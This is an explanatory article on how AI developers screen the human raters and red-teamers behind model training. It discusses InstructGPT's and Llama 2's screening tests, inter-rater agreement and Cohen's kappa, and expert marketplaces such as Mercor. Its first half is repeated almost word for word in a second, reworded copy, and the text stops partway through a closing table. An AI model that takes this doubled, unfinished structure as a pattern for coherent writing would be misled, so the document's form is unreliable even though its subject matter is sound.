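# Selecting and Vetting Human Raters and Red-Teamers Under a Fixed Rubric

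## What are raters, red-teamers and selection rubrics?

Raters are people whom AI developers pay or recruit to judge a model's output, for example by deciding which of two answers is better or whether a reply is safe. Research papers also call them annotators or labelers. Red-teamers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour so that its developer can find and fix the failure. Developers choose people for both jobs using a selection rubric, a fixed set of criteria such as a language requirement or a minimum score on sample tasks. The organisation that will use the work usually writes these criteria itself.

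Developers and researchers often report how frequently their raters agree with one another as a sign that the data are good. But if the organisation selected those raters because they judge as it does, some of the agreement may result from that selection.

### Where human judgement enters

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. That training alone does not make it follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, so developers use human judgement to train it to do both. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, is an early and well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors, selected partly by a screening test, to write examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using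 about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores. No person judged the answers at this stage, so the reward model extended the preferences of a few dozen people to answers that none of them had seen. Ouyang and colleagues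 acknowledge that the procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly.

Developers also use human judgement to evaluate the finished model. For InstructGPT, the contractors who had supplied the training data also did the main evaluations, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data, and found about the same rate of preference. Still, the 85% figure partly measures how well the model had learned what these particular contractors like.

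Red-teaming usually comes later, before release. Red-teamers ask a nearly finished model for forbidden material, often by disguising the request or spreading it over a long conversation, and the developer uses what they find to repair the model or decide whether to release it. Someone also has to judge whether each output counts as a failure, which is itself a rating task. Developers often want raters to agree, because matching labels support each other, but want red-teamers to find different failures, because finding the same one twice duplicates work. Criteria that suit one job may therefore be poor criteria for the other.

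Language models now do some of this work. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, lists them alongside crowdworkers, domain experts and academic researchers as sources of labels. A language model in this role is called a model judge. The course also warns that evaluation without humans becomes circular, because synthetic data must be checked against an outside reference.

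### Two rubrics, one author

The selection rubric is used to judge people. A second document, the task rubric, contains the written criteria admitted raters use to judge outputs, such as a definition of "unsafe" with examples and rules for hard cases. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers experienced in labelling projects, treats the two separately. It places writing guidelines under task design, and choosing a population of raters and deciding whether to test them under the management of people.

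In practice, the task rubric and the selection rubric overlap in the screening test. A screening test is a set of items for which the organisation has already fixed the right answers, called reference labels (many papers say "gold labels"). A candidate must match those labels at a set rate to be admitted, so the organisation's reading of the task rubric becomes a criterion for selecting people.

Suppose a developer wants to find unsafe replies about medicines. Its policy staff write a task rubric under which any reply that gives a specific dose counts as unsafe. They label 20 sample replies and admit candidates who match at least 16 of the labels. Six of the replies give the ordinary, correct dose of a common painkiller. A nurse who considers this information safe and useful marks all six as safe, matches the other 14 labels, and does not get the job. The staff later measure how often the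 admitted raters agree and report a high figure.

Nothing in this story is dishonest, and the developer may have good reasons for a strict line on doses. But the same staff wrote both rubrics, wrote the reference labels and read the results, so nobody else had a chance to show that the line was in the wrong place. The people most likely to say so had left at the first step. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed raised a related worry that if the labelled items do not represent the underlying concept well, checks against them will systematically miss problems.

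The nurse failed a fair test if the developer wanted raters to apply its standard (prescriptive labelling), but if it wanted their own judgement (descriptive labelling), the test removed the information the developer was paying for.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and valid if it captures what it is said to capture. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability but, by itself, rather weak evidence of validity.

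Raters can agree with each other and with their own earlier answers and still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. One claim is that a recent study proves that coffee cures depression, and the correct label is "false". Two raters who don't know whether such a study exists could both choose "unverifiable", then choose it again when they see the claim a week later.

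Chew and colleagues have a way of writing down where such mistakes come from. They treat the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error caused by the item itself (an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image), ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is temporary noise such as fatigue. The raters who misjudge the coffee claim share a β error. Hiring more raters like them will not average out this error, because it biases them all in the same direction.

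Selection mainly affects ρ. Used well, it removes people who are careless or lack the knowledge the task requires. But if a selection rubric admits only people who share a tendency, that tendency no longer produces disagreement, yet it still shifts every label. An analyst looking only at the agreement figures could not tell this from an improvement in accuracy.

For some tasks there may be no single μ_j, and each rater may have a true value of their own. Chew and colleagues extend the model to allow for this. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that reasonable people who fully understand what a task is for can still disagree about the answer, and that the "ground truth" is then undefined. A contested item is one on which careful, informed people disagree because their values or backgrounds differ.

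Fleisig and colleagues give a practical reason why so many projects rely on agreement. Spam and inconsistent work are common when researchers buy labels from online crowds, and collecting several labels per item and checking whether they agree offers some protection. People who click at random will not agree with each other much, so low agreement is a useful warning sign, even if high agreement proves less than people hope. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement and tried to get it high. Several said that agreement does not show that labels are correct, but they felt they needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

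Researchers seldom use other checks, such as giving the same rater the same item twice, some time apart. This helps to distinguish a settled difference of opinion from a mistake. Abercrombie and others, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such a check.

### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

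p_o = items with the same label ÷ all items

Take two raters, A and B, who each judge the same 100 model responses.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same label 85 times, so p_o is 0.85. But a third rater who marked every response "safe" without reading it would also agree with A 85 times out of 100. When most items fall into one category, raters can agree often even if they don't judge the items carefully.

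Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out labels at random while keeping to their own overall rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

A says "safe" 85% of the time and B 90%, so by chance both would say "safe" on 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the items and "unsafe" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. Chance agreement p_e is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is exactly what the careless third rater gets against A.

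The same 85% agreement gives a higher kappa when chance agreement is lower. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% of the recordings, but one calls 30% of them abnormal and the other 45%. Chance agreement is then only 0.52, and kappa is 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which I find the most natural way to see the contrast. The obstetricians disagree about a third as often as chance would predict, and raters A and B about two thirds as often.

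## What are raters, red-teamers and selection rubrics?

Raters are people whom AI developers pay or recruit to judge a model's outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers or deciding whether a reply is safe. Research papers also call them annotators or labelers. Red-teamers try to make a model behave in harmful or forbidden ways so that its developer can find and fix the failures. Developers select people for both jobs using a selection rubric, a fixed set of criteria such as a language requirement or a minimum score on sample tasks. The organisation that will use the work usually writes the criteria itself.

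Developers and researchers often report how frequently their raters agree with one another as evidence that the data are good. But if the same organisation chose those raters because their judgments matched its own, some of the agreement may result from that selection.

### Where human judgement enters

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. This training alone does not make it follow instructions or decline dangerous requests, so developers use human judgement to teach it to do both. InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, is an early and well-documented example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these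 examples, using about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

The comparisons were used to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered prompts from a third set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training pushed the language model towards higher scores. No person judged the answers at this stage. The reward model extended the preferences of a few dozen people to answers that none of them had seen. Ouyang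 and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligned the language model with a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly.

Developers also use human raters to evaluate the finished model. For InstructGPT, the contractors who supplied the training data also carried out the main evaluations, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the largest GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues ran a preliminary check with held-out raters, who had produced none of the training data, and found preferences at about the same rate. Still, the 85% figure partly measures how well the model had learned the preferences of these particular contractors.

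Red-teaming usually comes later, before release. Red-teamers ask a nearly finished model for forbidden material, often in disguise or over a long conversation, and the developer uses what they find to repair the model or to decide whether to release it. Someone also has to decide whether an output counts as a failure, which is itself a rating task. A developer will often want raters to agree, because matching labels support each other, but want red-teamers to find different failures, because finding the same one twice duplicates work. Criteria that suit one job may therefore be poor criteria for the other.

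Language models now do some of this work. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list language models alongside crowdworkers, domain experts and academic researchers as sources of labels. A language model in this role is called a model judge. The course also warns that evaluation becomes circular without humans, because synthetic data must be checked against some outside reference.

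### Two rubrics, one author

The selection rubric is for judging people. Once admitted, raters judge outputs using the written criteria in a second document, the task rubric, which might define "unsafe", for example, with examples and rules for hard cases. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates the two in its map of the process, placing writing guidelines under task design, and choosing a population of raters and deciding whether to test them under managing people. The paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had experience of labelling projects.

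The task rubric and the selection rubric can overlap in a screening test. The organisation fixes the right answers to a set of items in advance, and these are its reference labels (many papers say "gold labels"). Candidates must match those labels at a set rate to qualify, so the organisation's own reading of the task rubric becomes a criterion for selecting people.

Suppose a developer wants to find unsafe replies about medicines. Its policy staff write a task rubric that counts any reply giving a specific dose as unsafe. They label 20 sample replies themselves and admit candidates who match at least 16 of the labels. Six of the replies give the ordinary, correct dose of a common painkiller. A nurse who considers this information safe and useful marks all six as safe, matches only the other 14 labels, and is rejected. The staff later measure how often the admitted raters agree and report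 a high figure.

No one in this story is dishonest, and the developer may have good reasons for a strict line on doses. But the same staff wrote both rubrics and the reference labels and read the results, and the people most likely to say the line was in the wrong place were gone after the first step. Two of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed raised a related worry that if the items with reference labels represent the underlying concept poorly, checks against them will systematically miss problems.

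If the developer wanted raters to apply its standard (prescriptive labelling), the nurse failed a fair test. But if it wanted raters to give their own judgement (descriptive labelling), the test removed the information that the developer was paying for.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and valid if it captures what it is said to capture. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability but, by itself, rather weak evidence of validity.

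*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which raters mark claims as true, false or unverifiable. One claim is that a recent study proves that coffee cures depression, and the correct label is "false". Two raters who don't know whether such a study exists might both choose "unverifiable", and do so again when they see the claim a week later. They would agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier answers, even though every label was wrong.

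Chew and colleagues have a way of writing down where such mistakes come from. They treat the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error due to the item itself (an ambiguous sentence, a blurred image), ρ_i is the rater's stable tendency, and σ_ijt is temporary noise from causes such as fatigue. The two raters who get the coffee claim wrong share a β error. Hiring more raters like them will not average it out, because it biases them all in the same direction.

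Selection mainly affects ρ. Used well, it removes people who are careless or lack the knowledge the task requires. But if a selection rubric admits only people who share a tendency, that tendency still shifts every label while no longer producing disagreement. An analyst with only the agreement figures could not tell whether disagreement fell for this reason or because the labels became more accurate.

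Some tasks may have no single μ_j, and Chew and colleagues extend their model so that each rater can have their own true value. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue that reasonable people who fully understand a task's purpose can still disagree about the answer, and that the "ground truth" is then undefined. A contested item is one on which careful and informed people disagree because their values or backgrounds differ.

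Fleisig and colleagues give a practical reason why so many projects rely on agreement between raters. Spam and inconsistent work are common when researchers buy labels from online crowds. Collecting several labels per item and checking whether they agree offers some protection. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning sign, even if high agreement proves less than people hope. Most of the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed calculated agreement and tried to achieve a high level of it. Several said that high agreement does not establish correctness, but they felt they often needed it for outsiders to accept their data.

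Researchers seldom use other checks, such as giving the same rater the same item twice, some time apart. This helps to separate a settled difference of opinion from a slip. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and others, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics research, reported such a check.

### Measuring agreement

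Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement:

p_o = items with the same label ÷ all items

Take two raters, A and B, who each judge the same 100 model responses.

| | B: safe | B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: unsafe | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same label 85 times out of 100, so p_o is 0.85. A third rater who marked every response "safe" without reading it would also agree with A 85 times. When most items fall into one category, raters can agree often without much skill.

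Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each rater handed out labels at random while keeping to their own overall rates:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

A says "safe" 85% of the time and B 90%, so by chance both would say "safe" on 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the items and "unsafe" on 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. Chance agreement p_e is their sum, 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The careless third rater has a kappa of exactly 0 with A.

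The same 85% agreement can also give a much higher kappa. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 85% of the recordings, and one calls 30% of them abnormal while the other calls 45% abnormal. Chance agreement is only 0.52, so kappa is 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. The obstetricians disagree about a third as often as expected by chance, whereas A and B disagree about two thirds as often.

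A safety team would probably care most about the "unsafe" label, where agreement is lower. Agreement on a single label is twice the number of items that both raters gave that label, divided by the number of times the two raters used it in total. That comes to 91% for "safe" and 10 ÷ 25, or 40%, for "unsafe".

The agreement score depends partly on which measure is chosen. One published variant of kappa defines chance as the toss of a fair coin, which lowers p_e to 0.5 and gives A and B a score of 0.70 on the same labels. Harvey and colleagues cite a tally of 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent, and note that nobody has settled what value counts as good. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are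 worse than others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, think that weighted measures of this family suit many labelling tasks better than kappa does, but concede that their values are even harder to interpret. None of these measures compares labels with the right answer, so raters who all make the same mistake can still score high.

### Two ways in which selection can go wrong

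Survey researchers have long divided errors into measurement error and representation error. In *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in data from online platforms, measurement error is the gap between the true value and the answer a person gives, and representation error concerns how well a result generalises to the population the researchers want to describe. For raters, measurement error is about whether the label is correct, and representation error is about who does the labelling.

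Selecting people who cannot or will not do the task well produces measurement error. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, list several ways this happens in surveys and probably in labelling too: people misunderstand a word in the question, skip the instructions, or settle for the first acceptable answer to save effort. A qualification test is a sensible defence if it tests the ability the task needs.

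Representation error is harder to see, because each rater may be doing careful work. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a health insurance survey in which researchers hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People in waiting rooms are more likely to have insurance, so the survey overstates coverage even if every respondent answers truthfully. Similarly, a keen cyclist who is fed up with cars in the bike lane is more likely to accept a job labelling photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others would not. In general, the bias arises when a person's chance of taking part correlates with their chance of giving a particular label.

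In the cyclist example, that correlation arises by accident from who volunteers, but a screening test creates it on purpose, since admission depends directly on the labels a candidate gives. On a factual task this is the purpose of the test, and few people would object. On contested items, the same test can reduce measurement error, as the developer defines it, while increasing representation error. Eckman and colleagues note that test items, feedback and training may all make raters more uniform, and that survey researchers don't want this because surveys are meant to capture the differences between people.

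The two families of error also apply to red-teamers, with attacks in place of opinions. A red-teamer may misjudge whether an output breaks the rules, which is a measurement error. The team may also lack people who would think of certain attacks. If nobody on it speaks Swahili, it is unlikely to find failures that occur only in Swahili, however skilled its members are.

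## How have AI developers screened the people who rate model outputs?

OpenAI's 2022 account of how it chose the raters for InstructGPT is still among the most detailed any developer has given. The company found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. Several other teams of that period screened raters in much the same way, by answering a set of questions themselves and hiring the people whose answers came closest to theirs. Since then, some recruitment has moved towards credentialed professionals, and the large developers have published much less about whom they choose and why.

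### InstructGPT's four criteria

Earlier OpenAI projects had mostly asked raters to compare summaries. InstructGPT's raters would see whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface, some of it sexual, violent or political, and OpenAI wanted people who would notice when a reply might harm or offend someone. Ouyang and colleagues describe four criteria for choosing raters from a pool of candidates.

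- **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers put together a set of prompts and replies, some of which could provoke strong negative feelings. They labelled the set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- **Ranking replies.** Candidates ranked several model replies to the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
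- **Writing.** Candidates answered a small number of sensitive prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
- **Self-declared ability.** Candidates answered the question "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?"

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise sensitive speech about many different groups. Ouyang and colleagues explain that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which groups they felt able to recognise such speech about. They describe no separate check on whether candidates could actually do so.

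The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. Self-declared ability has no natural score, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised data. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how many candidates they tested, how many items the tests contained or how many people they admitted from below a cutoff, so readers cannot work out how selective the process was.

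Three of the four criteria measured candidates against the researchers' own judgement, which could work against the purpose of the fourth. A candidate who flags a slur against her own community that the researchers have never heard will lose marks for it. The 75% cutoff leaves some room for this, since on a 40-item test she could disagree with the researchers ten times and still pass, provided she made no actual mistakes.

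After hiring the raters, OpenAI's researchers trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They kept the team small partly to make this close contact possible. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues mention no second screening for the new priorities. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so raters' personal tendencies usually went into the training data without a check by a second rater.

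OpenAI later sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. There are no matching figures for rejected candidates, so it is impossible to tell from the survey whether the screening test changed the make-up of the group. A partial comparison is possible with the held-out raters, whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues report that these raters agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened raters did (77% against 73%).

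### Matching the developer's answers

OpenAI had already selected raters by agreement in 2020, when it trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, talked through the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group.

New raters on this project went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers, though it published neither figure. Someone who disagreed at first could learn the researchers' preferences and still pass, so a high score at the end might reflect either good judgement or familiarity with those preferences.

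The checks continued after admission. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a pool shared with other raters, and the researchers sometimes did the task themselves for comparison. They showed raters cases of disagreement and dismissed the lowest performers. To detect any drift in raters' standards over time, they repeated one kind of comparison in most batches, between summaries from a fixed model and summaries written by people, and watched whether the raters' preferences shifted.

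On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, with a margin of four points either way. Agreement among researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the cases with each other. On a task this subjective, InstructGPT's 75% cutoff would not be lenient, because it would require candidates to agree with a researcher about as often as another researcher would. The two projects used different tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

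OpenAI also tried excluding labels from raters who agreed less with the researchers, but this did not improve the reward model. Its other attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate. The first result suggests that, among raters who had passed the initial threshold, agreement with the researchers was a poor guide to how useful a rater's labels were for training. It is weaker evidence about the threshold itself, since the comparison included only raters who had passed it.

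Meta used a longer series of tests to screen raters for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They then answered 42 questions that covered sensitive topics and ranking answers, and included two writing samples that staff reviewed by hand. In another test, candidates graded replies or ranked different replies to the same prompt, and passed if they agreed with the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. They also wrote replies to at least six prompts of their choice from a set of 18, and staff judged whether the writing was good enough to use in production.

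Meta's pass mark of more than 26 out of 31 means at least 27, or 87%, which is well above OpenAI's 75%. But how selective each test was also depends on how hard its questions were. If Meta's questions had fairly obvious answers, an 87% pass mark could exclude fewer people than a 75% pass mark on questions that were close calls. Meta also took its reference labels from several team members, and in its description it gives no rule for questions on which they disagreed.

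It is also unclear which raters took these tests. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what large developers have published about their use of human feedback, Chalkidis (2025) interprets the tests as part of Meta's work on example answers. He could not establish whether the people who compared model replies also took them. This matters because Meta collected about 1.4 million such comparisons.

AlpacaFarm, an academic project that used language models to simulate human raters, chose its human raters with a test written by five students on the project. The students labelled a shared set of comparisons and kept 25 on which a majority of them agreed, though some of those majorities may have been only three to two. They then admitted the 16 candidates who agreed with them most often. There was no fixed pass mark, so a candidate's chances depended on who else applied as well as on their own answers.

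For the main task, AlpacaFarm instructed its raters to use their own judgement and preferences, including which reply they found more pleasing. But it had selected the raters whose preferences came closest to those of five students. In the terms used earlier, the task rubric was largely descriptive, while selection was based on agreement with a particular standard.

The students also compared each rater's choices with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One rater agreed with it only about half the time, far less than the others, so they stopped working with that person and deleted their labels. Choosing at random between two replies would produce about the same agreement, so careless work is a plausible explanation. The check is somewhat circular, though, because AlpacaFarm went on to measure how well simulated raters, some built on GPT-4, matched the human ones. Removing a person who disagreed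 with GPT-4 would tend to make that match look slightly better.

In 2022, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recruited raters mainly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. It took workers in the United States who held the marketplace's "master" qualification, then picked those who did the most work. According to Chalkidis, the company did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. It also left raters largely free to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get more varied data.

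Anthropic dropped the test of whether raters agreed with its researchers, so raters could disagree without losing their place. This removed one way a developer can make its raters more uniform, but other kinds of selection remained. The recruitment channel determined who was available, a rule that favoured prolific workers gave an advantage to people with many free hours, and the restriction to the United States excluded most of the world. About 68% of the raters were White, and more than 70% had a university degree.

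### Recruiting professionals

Tests of this kind work only if the developer's staff know the right answers. A researcher can probably judge a summary of a Reddit post, but may not be able to tell whether a model has given sound advice on a heart condition or a tax dispute. If a developer hires a cardiologist because its own staff lack the knowledge, it makes little sense to test the cardiologist by checking for agreement with the staff.

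One response to this problem is the expert marketplace, a company that recruits specialists and supplies them to AI developers. Mercor, a large marketplace that began as a general recruiting business, told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, about 80% of them in the United States. The contractors have no set hours; some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

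Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with Mercor's chief executive, discusses poets who grade verse for $150 an hour and economists who design evaluations. Some work on the platform is less specialised. One contractor in Fortune's account, who had a background in news and social-media marketing, spent her time transcribing videos and rating the quality of model-generated videos.

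Mercor uses software for much of its vetting. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, an AI system conducts structured 20-minute video interviews, and the company had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. That figure and the 30,000 hires cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor’s Medical Role* (2025), a first-hand account on a personal blog, also describes an AI interview, for a part-time contractor role open to doctors. One blog post is weak evidence, but it suggests that the automated interviews extended to medical roles.

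People still do some of the interviewing. Hackajob's *EPM Recruiter* (2026) is an August job advertisement for human interviewers to help Mercor vet shortlisted experts in law, finance, healthcare and engineering for an unnamed AI developer. The interviewers talk to each expert for about 20 minutes and assess, among other things, their depth of knowledge and communication skills. The advertisement describes the project as work on pre-training data, the material from which a model first learns, so the experts may not all be rating outputs.

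An interview measures something different from the tests that OpenAI and Meta used. It may show whether a lawyer knows the law and can explain it, but it is less likely to show how the lawyer would rank two imperfect contracts, or whether another good lawyer would rank them the same way. A marketplace or its client could add a rating test after the interview, and some projects may do so. But admission by interview need not depend on matching a set of reference labels, which removes one way a developer's opinions can influence who is selected. Whether the experts give better ratings is a separate empirical question.

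Interviews also let the marketplace decide what a strong candidate looks like, and the developer may never see the people who failed. If an automated interviewer gives higher marks to fluent, confident speakers, it will do so across every project that uses it. OpenAI's researchers applied their preferences to a few dozen raters, whereas a preference built into a widely used interview could affect hundreds of thousands of applicants. Contrary Research gives the length and format of Mercor's interviews, but not enough detail to tell whether the interviews have such a bias.

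Practical rules narrow the pool further. Mercor's *Expert Interviewer* listing, for a similar interviewing job, excludes candidates on H-1B and STEM OPT visas, which allow skilled foreign workers and recent science graduates to work in the United States. It also offers up to $960 for each successful referral. People tend to refer former colleagues and classmates, so referrals are a good way to find qualified candidates quickly, but not to find people who were trained differently. This risks what survey researchers call a representation error, even if every recruit is excellent.

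The experts' work has changed too. InstructGPT's raters applied a task rubric that OpenAI's researchers had written. One theme of the Foody interview is that AI developers need rubrics more than raw text. An economist might write the criteria for a good policy analysis, which people or a model judge would then apply to thousands of outputs. An expert who writes the rubric has much more influence over the result, so the choice of expert matters more. Two economists with equally good credentials might disagree about whether an analysis of rent control should give more weight to housing supply or to the security of current tenants. If the developer hires only one of them, the data won't show that disagreement.

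Most of this evidence comes from Mercor itself, from advertisements, and from sources with a stake in the industry. It shows that large-scale recruitment of specialists and automated interviews exist, but it cannot show what proportion of the raters behind any particular model were recruited this way.

### What developers disclose about their raters

The developers' own reports do little to fill this gap. Chalkidis, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, examined the public documentation for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He graded how well the documentation for each family answered the same ten questions, including one about how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. His survey appeared in August 2025 and covers models up to GPT-5, released that month.

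Nearly all the useful information came from InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 work and Llama 2. Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI hired or screened raters for GPT-4 and its successors, or about how Meta did so after Llama 2, although the Llama 4 documentation mentions data from outside vendors. He found no information on how raters were selected for Gemma or Qwen, though Alibaba did outline its labelling criteria for Qwen 2.5, including truthfulness, conciseness and the avoidance of bias.

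Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, and similar documentation for Claude 4, describes data workers who choose between model outputs, evaluate outputs against various criteria and attack models to find weaknesses. Several outside platforms recruit and manage these workers. Chalkidis found no account of how the platforms decide who qualifies. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic explained whom it hired and why it did not filter workers by agreement.

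Google said in its report on the first Gemini models that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for certain data collection and evaluation projects. OpenAI, by contrast, believed it could not legally hire contractors on such grounds. But Google may consider diversity without using it as a hiring criterion, and Chalkidis could not tell whether the policy covered the people who compared model outputs.

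Even careful readers can misinterpret detailed disclosures. Chalkidis describes 53% of InstructGPT's raters as based in Southeast Asia. In OpenAI's survey, 53% is the share of respondents who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and only 19 people replied. Publishing the location of all raters, separately from their ethnicity, would have prevented the confusion.

Chalkidis thinks developers now disclose less of this information mainly because they have shifted their attention to reasoning and tool use, may have little new to report about human feedback, and increasingly train on data that models produce. He considers commercial secrecy a possible but less important cause. For the most recent systems in his survey, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, he could not tell from the documentation whether developers used human preference data at all.

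The growth of expert marketplaces suggests that human judgement still matters, since a company that hires 30,000 contractors in a year has customers for their work. Those contractors may be writing rubrics and difficult test questions rather than comparing pairs of replies, in which case the older style of disclosure would miss much of what they do. Chalkidis is also concerned about what he calls labour obfuscation. Journalists have documented large-scale outsourcing of this work to poorer countries, but the reports he examined do not acknowledge it.

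His survey measures what developers disclose, and a developer that publishes nothing may still screen its raters carefully. It also omits several developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, and all reports from 2026. Still, for most of the model families he examined, an outsider could not reconstruct the selection rubric from the public record. The table summarizes what is known about the main cases.

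| Project and criterion | Who set it | How they measured it | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: flagging sensitive text | OpenAI's researchers | Agreement with the researchers' labels | Soft cutoff of 75%, but not the number of items |
| InstructGPT: ranking replies | OpenAI's researchers | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | Soft cutoff of 75%, but not the number of items |
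| InstructGPT: writing | OpenAI's researchers | Researchers' grades from 1 to 7, averaged | Soft cutoff of 6 |
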